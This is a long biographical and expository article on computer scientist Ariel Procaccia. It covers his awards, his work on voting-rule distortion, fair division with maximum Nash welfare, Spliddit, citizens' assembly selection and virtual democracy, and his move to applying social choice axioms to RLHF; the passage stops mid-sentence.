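# Ariel Procaccia: a career in computational social choice and the turn to AI alignment

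## Career, posts and awards

Ariel Procaccia is an Israeli-American computer scientist at Harvard University. He studies how groups make collective decisions when their members want different things, such as choosing a winner, dividing the rent or selecting a panel of citizens. Since 2023 he has also applied this theory to the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. In an interview for *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making?*, a page from Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences, he described the task common to all of this work: "define fairness precisely, then build algorithms that bring that definition to life."

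### Voting rules and axioms

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Its basic object is the voting rule, which turns everyone's preferences into a winner or a collective ranking. Most political elections use plurality, in which each voter names a favourite and the option with the most votes wins. The French engineer Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different rule, now called the Borda count, in 1770. An option scores a point each time a voter prefers it to another option, and the option with the highest total wins.

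The two rules can disagree even in a very small election. Procaccia (2008), in *Computational Voting Theory*, his doctoral thesis, gives an example with four voters and three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | a | b |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | b | a | c |

Under plurality, c wins with two votes, against one each for a and b. Borda gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so a wins with 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, against 4 for c and 3 for b. Half the voters rank c first and the other half rank it last, while every voter ranks a first or second.

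Counting votes cannot settle which option should win, so theorists compare voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule must have in every case. One axiom is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. Another requires the collective order of two options to depend only on how voters order those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, the only rule that satisfies both is a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking.

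Computational social choice studies voting and fair division with the tools of computer science. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* that classical theorists had mostly ignored how much computation it takes to find a result. But nobody would accept a rule whose winner takes years to compute. The field got its name only in 2006, in the announcement of a workshop in Amsterdam.

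### The Hebrew University and the thesis

Procaccia took a B.Sc. in mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2004 and stayed for a doctorate under Jeffrey Rosenschein, who had worked since the 1980s on how software agents negotiate with one another. His thesis is dated September 2008, but he lists the degree under 2009 in an online CV, so both years appear in accounts of his life.

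Procaccia's thesis is subtitled "Of the Agents, By the Agents, For the Agents", where "agents" means software programs as much as people. He wrote in the introduction that models from social choice theory often fit people badly but fit rational programs rather better. He hoped the thesis would establish "computational voting theory" as a subfield with its own name. The thesis has three parts, on approximation, learning and manipulation.

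The first part concerns voting rules whose winners are hard to compute. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland* as Lewis Carroll, proposed electing the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options in voters' rankings to beat every rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Computing that number is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as elections grow. With Rosenschein and Michal Feldman, Procaccia found a fast algorithm that estimates it to within a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of options. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can do substantially better. A related rule by H. Peyton Young scores an option by the largest set of voters among whom it beats every rival. Approximation doesn't help with this rule, because even telling a score of zero from a positive score is NP-hard.

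The second part of the thesis has two chapters on machine learning. One is about learning a voting rule from examples of who should win. A modest number of examples is enough for the family that contains plurality and Borda, but rules that work like knockout tournaments can require exponentially many. The other chapter, joint work with Ofer Dekel and Felix Fischer, is about people who supply training data and may lie because they care about what the machine learns from it. In the simplest case, each person cares about the machine's answer at a single point. No group of people can then gain by lying if the machine minimises the total absolute error, but this guarantee fails if it minimises squared error. The intuition is that one person who exaggerates can move a mean a long way but barely moves a median. This chapter is the part of the thesis closest to Procaccia's later work on AI alignment,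 where the data also come from people who disagree.

The third part is about voters who lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting preferences. In the small election above, c wins under plurality, though voter 4 likes c least. If voter 4 votes for a instead of b, a ties with c, and if ties go to a, voter 4 gets a winner they prefer to c.

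John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick had suggested in the late 1980s that voting rules might resist manipulation because a useful lie, even if one exists, is too hard to find. Coalitions have particular trouble because their members must coordinate. Suppose voters 2 and 3, who want c, try to defeat a under Borda by ranking it last. If only one of them does so, all three options tie at four points. If both do, b, the option they both like least, wins with five. Several researchers later proved that manipulation is NP-hard under various rules, and some designed new rules to make it so.

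Procaccia and Rosenschein doubted that NP-hardness protects elections from manipulation, because it describes only the worst case. A rule could be hard to manipulate in a few contrived elections and easy to manipulate in nearly all others. They built a simple greedy algorithm for manipulation by coalitions and showed that, when the number of options is fixed, it usually succeeds under rules such as Borda, even on elections drawn from a distribution meant to concentrate on hard cases. It is debatable whether that distribution captures the hard cases, and Procaccia conceded in the thesis that the choice might be controversial.

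In their other result, they avoid the difficulty by asking how large a coalition has to be. With *n* voters, the threshold is about the square root of *n*. A coalition much smaller than that can almost never change the winner, while a much larger one is either nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail, depending on easily checked features of the voters' preferences. This is roughly because, when *n* people vote independently and no option has a built-in lead, chance alone separates the leading scores by about the square root of *n*, so the threshold in an electorate of a million is around a thousand voters. There are therefore few elections in which it is hard to tell whether a coalition can succeed. The proof covers scoring rules such as plurality and Borda and assumes that voters decide independently, which is only partly true of real electorates.

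The university's page limit kept a good deal of Procaccia's other work out of the thesis, including his early research on distortion, the welfare a voting rule can lose because it has only limited information about preferences. The thesis won the Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award, which the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) gives for the best thesis in that area. The selection committee found in it "fundamental contributions to computational social choice theory", according to Miles (2009), in *Winner of IFAAMAS-08 Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award announced*. IFAAMAS counts it as the 2008 award, though it was announced in April 2009.

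### From Microsoft to Carnegie Mellon and Harvard

Procaccia spent 2008–2009 as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel and the next two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, supported by a Rothschild fellowship. In 2011 he joined the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor. He became an associate professor in 2017 and got tenure in 2018.

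Nisarg Shah, one of his first doctoral students there, started the same autumn. Shah later also won the Victor Lesser award, for a thesis on optimal social decision-making, and is now a professor at the University of Toronto and a frequent co-author of Procaccia's. Another student, Nika Haghtalab, whom Procaccia advised jointly with Avrim Blum, won Carnegie Mellon's prize for the best computer science dissertation.

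Procaccia also edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) during his Pittsburgh years, with Felix Brandt, Vincent Conitzer, Ulle Endriss and Jérôme Lang. Thirty-six researchers contributed to its nineteen chapters. About half the book covers voting, and the rest covers fair allocation, coalition formation and a few other topics. The editors noted that economists do not always count fair allocation and coalition formation as social choice. These topics became part of the computational field for what the editors called sociological reasons, because the same people happened to work on all of them. Procaccia is one of those people, and his own chapter is on cake cutting, the problem of fairly dividing something when people value its parts differently.

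Procaccia joined Harvard in 2020 as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science, having written in July 2019 that he would start on 1 January. He held that chair until 2025, when he became the Alfred and Rebecca Lin Professor.

In the same year, according to the dates in his CV, Procaccia became a Visiting Researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, a post he holds alongside his Harvard chair. This is relevant when reading his recent work because Meta trains the kind of language models that his alignment research is about.

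In May 2026 Harvard also made him a Harvard College Professor, a five-year appointment for excellence in undergraduate teaching. Five senior faculty members received it that year. His best-known course, "Optimized Democracy", treats voting rules, redistricting and the choice of representatives as mathematical problems. It is officially for graduate students, but undergraduates fill half the seats. The class has room for 45 students, and as many as 230 have petitioned to get in, according to Harvard SEAS's *Ariel Procaccia Named a Harvard College Professor*.

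### Awards

The best-known of the earlier prizes is the Computers and Thought Award, which Procaccia won in 2015. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives it, normally every two years, to outstanding young scientists in the field. Royalties from *Computers and Thought*, a book edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, funded the award at first. Winners since 1971 include Terry Winograd, Stuart Russell, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng. IJCAI (2015) recognised Procaccia's contributions to computational social choice and computational economics, and "efforts to make advanced fair division techniques more widely accessible". The last phrase must refer to Spliddit, a website for dividing rent, goods and credit. Procaccia had launched it the year before, as Spice (2015) reported for Carnegie Mellon in *Ariel Procaccia Wins Computers and Thought Award*.

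Procaccia received two general fellowships, one from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 2015 as one of 126 young researchers across the sciences, and one from the John Simon Guggenheim Foundation in 2018 in a class of 173 scholars, artists and scientists. The Guggenheim Foundation's profile, *Ariel D. Procaccia*, describes his work as being at the intersection of artificial intelligence, theoretical computer science and economics, and mentions the websites he founded to bring it to the public.

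Economists and game theorists have also honoured Procaccia's work, which is less usual for a computer scientist. Every two years, the Society for Social Choice and Welfare awards its prize to one or two researchers aged 40 or under for excellent work in social choice theory and welfare economics. Procaccia shared the 2020 prize with Pietro Ortoleva of Princeton and has sat on the society's executive council since 2023. The Game Theory Society awards the Kalai Prize every four years to one paper at the border of game theory and computer science. Procaccia, Shah and four co-authors won it in 2024 for a paper on maximum Nash welfare, a method of sharing out goods that cannot be split. The Game Theory Society called the finding "a striking result" and said the paper had clearly influenced later research in fair division.

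In 2020 IFAAMAS gave its Influential Paper Award to "Approximate mechanism design without money", which Procaccia wrote with Moshe Tennenholtz. The paper is about procedures that give people no reason to lie, without using payments, but produce somewhat worse results than the best possible. It extends a concern of his thesis, and the award committee said it had formally started the field of the same name. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* gave its 2022 Prominent Paper Award to "Optimal social choice functions: A utilitarian view", a paper on distortion which he wrote with five co-authors.

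In 2024 SIGecom, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) group for economics and computation, gave Procaccia its Mid-Career Award for "breakthroughs in theory and practice of democracy and social choice" and for contributions to SIGecom itself. Those contributions presumably include editing the group's publication, *SIGecom Exchanges*, and co-chairing the programme committee of its 2020 conference.

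Also in 2024, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him a Fellow for "foundational work on economic paradigms and practical impact on governance and group decisions", according to Harvard SEAS's *Procaccia elected to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. The ACM also made him a Fellow, one of 71 it announced in January 2026, though he lists the honor under 2025. Harvard SEAS reported that the ACM chose him for his contributions to "artificial intelligence, algorithms and society, including foundational work and practical impact". The practical work recognized in 2015 was making fair division accessible; by the time of these fellowships, it also included governance. The achievements named in all these citations are in voting, fair division and the design of democratic procedures, and none of the citations mentions language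 models.

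## The research on voting and fair division that the awards recognised

### Distortion

A ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) measured how much worse an election's result can be without this information. They had software agents in mind, which usually assign an exact number, or utility, to every option, although an election uses only their rankings. An option's social welfare is the sum of all voters' utilities for it. The distortion of a voting rule is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option the rule picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings.

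Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B, and each voter's utilities for the two options add up to 1. Fifty-one voters have a utility of 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B. The other 49 have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. A wins the majority vote, but its welfare, the sum of the voters' utilities, is only 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. B's welfare is 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much.

Choosing B from the same rankings would be no safer, because the 51 might be the ones who care and the 49 nearly indifferent. Tossing a coin is safer, because the welfare of A and B always adds up to 100 here, so the toss yields 50 on average. Neither option can be worth more than 75.5 with these rankings, so the worst possible ratio is about 1.5, compared with 2.9 for majority rule.

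Plurality's distortion grows with the square of the number of options, *m*. With ten options, only a tenth of voters may rank the plurality winner first, and those voters may like all ten options equally and so value it at a tenth of a point each. Another option might be worth a full point to its own supporters and half a point to nearly everyone else, making it about fifty times as valuable. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that no rule without lotteries can achieve a better order of magnitude.

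The Borda count does far worse. Suppose three voters rank four options b-a-c-d, c-a-d-b and d-a-b-c. Option a wins under Borda with six points, against four for each of the others. But if each voter cares only about their favourite, option a is worth nothing to anybody and the distortion is infinite. This result is awkward for the theory because, as Alipour and Goyal note, theorists generally consider Borda a better rule than plurality, which discards most of what voters report and lets spoiler candidates change the outcome.

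In the prize-winning paper *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), Boutilier, Caragiannis, Procaccia and colleagues moved from judging existing voting rules to designing better ones, which could pick the winner by lottery. They assumed, as in the example above, that each voter's utilities sum to 1. Without that assumption, a single voter with an enormous utility for one option could make every lottery look bad.

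Even when each voter's values sum to 1, there is a limit to how far lotteries can reduce distortion. Suppose there are 100 options and 1,000 voters in ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10% or less. If that option's 100 supporters value nothing else, and the other 900 voters are indifferent and give every option 0.01, then it is worth 109 in total and every other option is worth 9. The lottery therefore yields at most 19 on average, and its distortion is at least 5.7. For *m* options, the same argument gives a minimum distortion that grows with √*m*.

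Boutilier and colleagues came close to this limit with a simple rule. An option that a voter ranks *k*th can be worth at most 1/*k* to that voter, because the options above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. The sum of these ceilings over all voters is the option's harmonic score. Half the time, the rule picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. The best option has a decent chance of winning if its score is high. If its score is low, its welfare must be low too, so a random pick loses little. The rule's distortion is at most 2√(*m*(ln *m* + 1)), and a more intricate rule in the same paper comes very close to the minimum.

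Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues closed the gap in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022). Their rule borrows from methods for electing representative committees. Distortion is high when a large group with strong feelings gets little weight while everyone else is indifferent, so it helps to spread the lottery over options that together represent most voters. They also report that distortion depends heavily on how preferences are modelled. If voters and options are points in a space and voters prefer options near them, some rule without lotteries has a distortion of only 3, however many options there are.

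These formulas are of little use for votes with few options. Picking an option completely at random guarantees a distortion of at most *m*, and the harmonic rule's bound is lower than that only when there are 15 or more options. Most real decisions have fewer. RoboVote is a free voting website that Procaccia (2016), in *RoboVote*, presented as offering "optimization-driven methods for making collective decisions". On that site, 98.3% of votes had ten options or fewer. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, therefore computed exact distortion values for a family of lottery rules with up to five options. These values are much lower than those the general formulas give, and they change which rule is best.

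In practice it may be more useful to know the best lottery for the rankings voters actually submit, which are rarely the worst possible. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute it, and the method in the 2026 paper needs much less computation. It uses the fact that, in the worst case, each voter splits their point evenly over their top few options and gives the rest nothing, which leaves a computer far fewer cases to consider.

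A more basic objection is that distortion measures a rule by its worst case, "no matter how frequently such a profile may appear in practice", as *Beyond the worst case* (2023) puts it. Boutilier and colleagues also considered averages, and found that Borda has the highest expected welfare if every voter's utility for every option is an independent random number from the same interval. In the worst case, though, Borda is disastrous. Real voters are neither random nor adversarial, and Procaccia has kept looking for something in between. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023), which he wrote with four co-authors, is about expected distortion.

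Whether to add up utilities at all is also open to question. In the example with A and B, the sum favours B only because a point is assumed to mean the same for every voter, which cannot be confirmed from rankings. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions fail in some settings. They were thinking of uses such as recommender systems and product design, where total satisfaction is a reasonable goal. It is less obviously the right goal for an election. Researchers have done less work on other measures of welfare, according to *Optimal Voting* (2026).

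### Sharing goods that cannot be split

Lotteries are a poor fit for siblings who divide an inheritance once and must live with the result. The usual test for such a division is envy-freeness, which means that nobody values another person's share more than their own. But if the only item is a boat that two people want, one of them will envy the other. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker requirement called envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one person to envy another only if removing some single good from the other's share would end the envy.

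Taking turns to pick is enough to achieve this, because a later picker can envy an earlier one only because of the first pick. But taking turns can be wasteful, since two people might both gain by trading one good for several others. A division is Pareto optimal if no other division would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. It's hard to get both properties. Maximising either the sum of utilities or the smallest utility can leave more envy than the weaker test allows. Even the division with the largest sum among those that pass the test may not be Pareto optimal.

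Procaccia and his co-authors proved that maximising the product of utilities always achieves both. The product is called Nash welfare, after John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining. Suppose Ann values a boat, a piano and a clock at 6, 3 and 1, and Ben values them at 5, 1 and 4. If one of them gets everything, the product is zero. The other divisions are as follows:

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's value | Ben's value | Product |
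|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat, piano | clock | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| boat | piano, clock | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| piano | boat, clock | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| piano, clock | boat | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| boat, clock | piano | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| clock | boat, piano | 1 | 6 | 6 |

In the division with the highest product, Ben gets a clock he values at 4 and envies Ann, who gets a boat and a piano he values at 6 together. If the boat were removed from her share, he would no longer envy her, because he values the piano at 1.

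The proof is short. The allocation is Pareto optimal because a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the product. For envy, suppose that Ben values his own share at *x* and would still envy Ann after the removal of any one good from hers. Suppose he is then given the good in her share with the lowest ratio of her value to his, and that he values it at *g*. His utility grows by a factor of (*x* + *g*)/*x*. Because he valued her whole share at more than *x* + *g*, and this good has the lowest ratio, she loses less than a fraction *g*/(*x* + *g*) of her utility. His proportional gain outweighs her loss, so the product rises, which is impossible if it was already at its maximum.

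The table also shows a weakness of the rule. If Ann gets only the boat, she values her share at 6 and Ben's at 4, while Ben values both shares at 5. Neither envies the other, and the division is Pareto optimal. The rule doesn't select it because moving the piano to Ann raises her utility by half and lowers Ben's by only a fifth. Anyone who puts avoiding envy first would choose differently. The "one good" in the definition can also be worth a lot. If an estate consists of a house and a lamp, giving the house to one heir and the lamp to the other satisfies the definition.

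The theorem also assumes that a person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, which fails for a pair of shoes or for two pianos in a small flat. Caragiannis and colleagues show that for some preferences of these kinds, no division has both properties. They defend the assumption as practical, because it is hard to ask people to value every possible bundle.

The case for the product is strong if one accepts the assumption. It was already known to be the only rule that compares divisions solely by the utilities they give people and guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) proves that it remains the only such rule even when the guarantee is weakened to envy-freeness up to any fixed number of goods.

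### Spliddit

Procaccia launched Spliddit in November 2014 with Jonathan Goldman, then an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon. It helped people divide rent, goods and credit for joint work, and later chores and taxi fares. Almost 40,000 people had used it by April 2015, according to Carnegie Mellon University. XRDS (2017), a student computing magazine, put the total at 100,000 in less than two and a half years.

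To split rent, each housemate states what every room is worth to them. Goldman and Procaccia explain in *Spliddit* (2014) that the site's first method raised the prices of rooms that too many people wanted and lowered the others, until nobody preferred another room at its price. Full envy-freeness is possible here because a lower rent can compensate for a worse room. The taxi tool used a concept from 1953 to charge each passenger their average contribution to the total fare. Procaccia said at the time that there were thousands of papers on the idea but, as far as he knew, no public service had ever used it.

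Goods were the hardest case. Users divided 1,000 points among the items, and the original method used an envy-free division if one existed. If not, it gave each of the *n* people at least 1/*n* of their total value where possible. Otherwise it fell back on the "maximin share", the value a person could secure by dividing the goods into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. Among the divisions that met the highest feasible standard, it chose the one with the largest total value.

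In January 2016, one of four brothers who had inherited more than 30 pieces of furniture wrote to Spliddit about a puzzling result from its demo. He had entered three people and five goods, each worth 200 to everyone, and one person got three goods while the others got one each. The method was working as designed. One good each met the maximin standard, because dividing five goods into three bundles always leaves a bundle with at most one. Every way of allocating the other two goods had the same total value, so the method could return any of them. Maximising the product of utilities gives the obvious split of two, two and one, because 400 × 400 × 200 is more than 600 × 200 × 200. Spliddit switched to this method on 24 May 2016.

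Finding the highest product is NP-hard, but Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a program that handles 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. They tested the method on 1,281 divisions recorded on the site. Everyone received their full maximin share in more than 95% of these divisions, and everyone received at least three quarters of it in the rest.

In experiments, however, participants judged the outcomes of fair-division algorithms less than fair about a third of the time, partly because the algorithms left out things that matter in real groups, such as altruism.

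### Choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who meet to discuss a public question and make recommendations. Two assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers usually send thousands of invitations at random, and typically 2 to 5% of recipients accept. The organisers then draw the panel from these volunteers.

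The pool of volunteers is never a representative sample of the population, since graduates, for example, volunteer more often than others. Organisers correct for this with quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. But quotas conflict with the principle that everyone should have an equal chance of selection. If a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten needs five of each, each graduate has about a 6% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 25% chance. Flanigan, Gölz, Procaccia and colleagues studied how small this unavoidable inequality can be in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, published in *Nature* in 2021.

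Earlier methods chose panel members one at a time, avoiding people whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of being selected. The new algorithm, LEXIMIN, computes a lottery over whole panels that all meet the quotas. It makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It then draws one panel from this lottery.

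The number of possible panels is enormous, but a fairly small set of them is always enough to build the fairest lottery. LEXIMIN starts with a few panels, finds the fairest lottery over those, and adds the panel expected to improve it most. It repeats this until no further panel would help, at which point the lottery is provably optimal. The same framework can maximise other measures of fairness, including the Nash welfare of the volunteers' chances.

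Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit, had used before. They had data from ten real assemblies, of which these are three:

| Organiser | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
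| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The improvement was large in nine of the ten cases. MASS LBP's assembly was the exception, because its quotas ruled out relatively few panels. The gain was also widespread. In the median case, 46% of the pool had a lower chance of being picked under LEGACY than the worst-off person had under LEXIMIN. The people whom LEGACY almost never picked tended to belong to several overrepresented groups at once. Even if such people volunteer more readily, that could not make up for the gap. The volunteer least likely to be picked typically had less than a hundredth of the average chance, and with acceptance rates of 2 to 5%, nobody can be a hundred times as likely as the average person to volunteer.

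The algorithm is free to use on the website Panelot and in an open-source tool. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation alone had used it to select more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned the result into a public draw. They numbered 1,000 panels from 000 to 999, and lottery machines produced the three digits. Volunteers could check their chance of being selected by looking up how many of the panels they were on.

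LEXIMIN equalises chances only within the pool, so it does not help people who never reply to the invitation. It also takes the quotas as given. Four of the five authors had warned in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) that quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee places for young women. Flanigan and colleagues examined such combined groups for only one assembly, where LEXIMIN represented them about as accurately as LEGACY had.

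LEXIMIN is also vulnerable to manipulation. It raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest, so a volunteer who falsely claims a scarce characteristic can gain a lot. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the opposite failure in a method called Minimax, which holds down the highest chances but often leaves many people with no chance. Different lotteries over panels can give every individual the same chance, so equality alone does not determine which lottery to use. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the most random lottery, which in its basic form gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance.

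In voting, fair division and sortition, Procaccia and his co-authors stated a criterion, found an algorithm that provably meets it and put the result on a public website. The proofs do not show that the criterion is the right one, and the brother with the furniture had found a case where it plainly wasn't. But because Spliddit's criterion was explicit, its makers could work out why he got an odd answer, and they replaced the criterion within five months.

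## From voting theory to AI: virtual democracy, generative social choice and public views

Voting rules and fair-division algorithms calculate an outcome from preferences that people have stated, but some decisions come too quickly or too often for people to be asked. There is no time to hold a vote when a car's brakes fail, and a food charity cannot poll everyone it works with each time a donation arrives. From 2017 Procaccia worked on a substitute called virtual democracy. This method collects people's answers to sample dilemmas, uses them to learn a model of each person's preferences, and combines the models' predicted votes when a real decision comes up.

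### The Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the idea to self-driving cars. In one of their dilemmas, a car with failed brakes can either crash into a wall, killing all three people inside, including a child, or swerve and run over an athlete and his dog, who are crossing against the signal. The data came from Moral Machine, an MIT website that asked visitors to choose between such outcomes. The website was meant for studying how people make these judgements, and the voting project began when the team realised they could use the same answers to automate decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person, somewhat fewer than the few dozen they suggest collecting.

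The model treats each option as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their age, gender and species. It represents a person's preferences as weights, one for each feature, and adds up the weighted features to get the option's typical utility for that person. Since people are not perfectly consistent, the model also adds random noise from a bell curve to each utility. With the amount of noise that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, a person chooses an option 84% of the time if its typical utility for them is one point higher than the alternative's. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the person's answers most likely.

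The team then added a step to the basic scheme, averaging everyone's weights into a single model of society. They proved that, with this model, the option with the highest typical utility wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The choice among such rules, which include plurality and Borda, therefore stops mattering, and the car only has to add up the features of each option and pick the highest total.

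This neatly answers a question that had occupied theorists since Borda, but averaging hides deep divisions, which are where the choice of rule can matter most. It treats two opposed camps as one population scattered around a compromise.

The main objection to this approach is that a majority can be morally wrong. If most people would rather save the young than the old, or the athletic than the overweight, a vote turns that preference into policy. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on a set of principles to program instead, and that an approximation society agrees on is the practical alternative. They would use the vote only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle it. They also quote an earlier suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views could cancel out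 individual moral mistakes.

The last argument works only for mistakes that differ from person to person, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share. The legal limit seems the better defence, since a legislature can ban the use of gender in a car's decisions whatever voters think, but the protection then comes from the law rather than the vote.

Averaging can also underrepresent minorities. Suppose 80% of people care only about how many lives an option saves, and 20% care only about whether the victims were obeying the signal. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the averaged model sides with the minority in about 16% of the cases where the two groups disagree, which is less than its 20% share of the population. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that this shortfall is general and grows as the groups'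 views move further apart. If people answer strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups' strategies settle into a stable pattern, because its members can exaggerate their weights until the average matches what they want. Procaccia's thesis had already dealt with this weakness of averages. A plain majority vote on each two-option dilemma would still be worse for the minority, which would never win. Following the model of one randomly chosen person would give it exactly 20%, though few people would want a car to decide that way.

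### Where donated food should go

The second test of virtual democracy had lower stakes and a better-defined electorate. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to deliver surplus food to organisations that feed people. Someone has to decide which organisation gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a system to recommend recipients, with the people affected as its voters. In his Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026), Procaccia reported that three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers took part.

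Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and the system learned their weights much as in the Moral Machine study. It could also represent a participant by an explicit scoring rule, and the team checked how well each kind of model predicted people's choices. But Lee and colleagues kept the participants' models separate instead of averaging them into one. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the resulting recommendations and makes the decision.

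Borda's distortion can be infinite, but the rule suits virtual elections because its result can withstand many errors in the predicted votes. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for rules whose result on the predicted rankings is likely to match the result on the true ones. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the true one, with large errors less likely than small ones. They proved that prediction errors are then unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose Borda scores clearly differ. An option's Borda score adds up many comparisons, so independent errors tend to cancel. Rules that follow the majority in every head-to-head contest lack this protection, because a few errors can flip a close contest. The theorem is less useful if the models err in the same direction, for example because they all leave out a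 feature that people care about.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and colleagues concluded that taking part had made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff had made decisions. The team evaluated the recommendations against past human decisions, comparing how widely the food was spread among recipients and how far it had to travel. One participant called the new method "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone, and another was struck by the thought that some organisations were being forgotten.

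This evidence is encouraging but modest. It comes from about two dozen people, some of whom were judging a system they had helped to build, and a comparison with past decisions cannot show how staff would use the advice. The project addresses part of the objection to the Moral Machine study, because its voters know the work and have a stake in it, and a person can overrule them. Choosing such a group would be harder for a product with a billion users.

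### From pairwise comparisons to language models

Virtual democracy needs enough answers from each person to learn a separate model. A common shortcut is to pool everybody's comparisons and fit one model. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) asked what this does when people disagree. They treated the fitting procedure as a voting rule and tested it against axioms from social choice theory.

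For a large class of models, including the one from the Moral Machine study, the fitted scores satisfy a form of unanimity, and winning more comparisons never hurts an option. But the scores do not always follow the majority. Suppose 51 people rank three options a-b-c, the other 49 rank them b-c-a, and everyone compares every pair. Option a beats each rival by 51 to 49. It wins 102 comparisons, while b wins 149, because everybody prefers b to c. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard member of the class, ranks options by total wins when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts b first.

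Whether this is a defect depends on one's view of majorities. Nobody in the example ranks b last, and 49 people rank a last. Still, anyone who fits such a model has in effect, perhaps unintentionally, chosen a voting rule.

The same question applies almost unchanged to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single reward model, usually a Bradley–Terry model, to everyone's answers. An important difference is that the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, which weakens the guarantees. Ge, Halpern and colleagues applied the axioms to RLHF in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They say that they began the project in September 2023 and built on this earlier line of work. Procaccia is an author of both papers.

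The intellectual influence is therefore documented, but the motive for turning to language models at that moment has to be inferred. Most of the explanation is probably that ChatGPT had come out ten months earlier, and millions of people were suddenly using a method with the same structure as a problem Procaccia had already studied.

### Generative social choice

Procaccia and his colleagues were also using language models as a tool for collective decisions. Voting theory normally starts from a fixed list of options that somebody has to draw up. In his 2026 lecture, Procaccia illustrated this with a mock ballot on how to solve Britain's problems in 2016 that listed leaving and staying in the European Union alongside exiling the royal family to California and giving up British cuisine for French. The best option may be one that nobody thought to include, and there is no record of what voters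 think about an option that does not exist yet.

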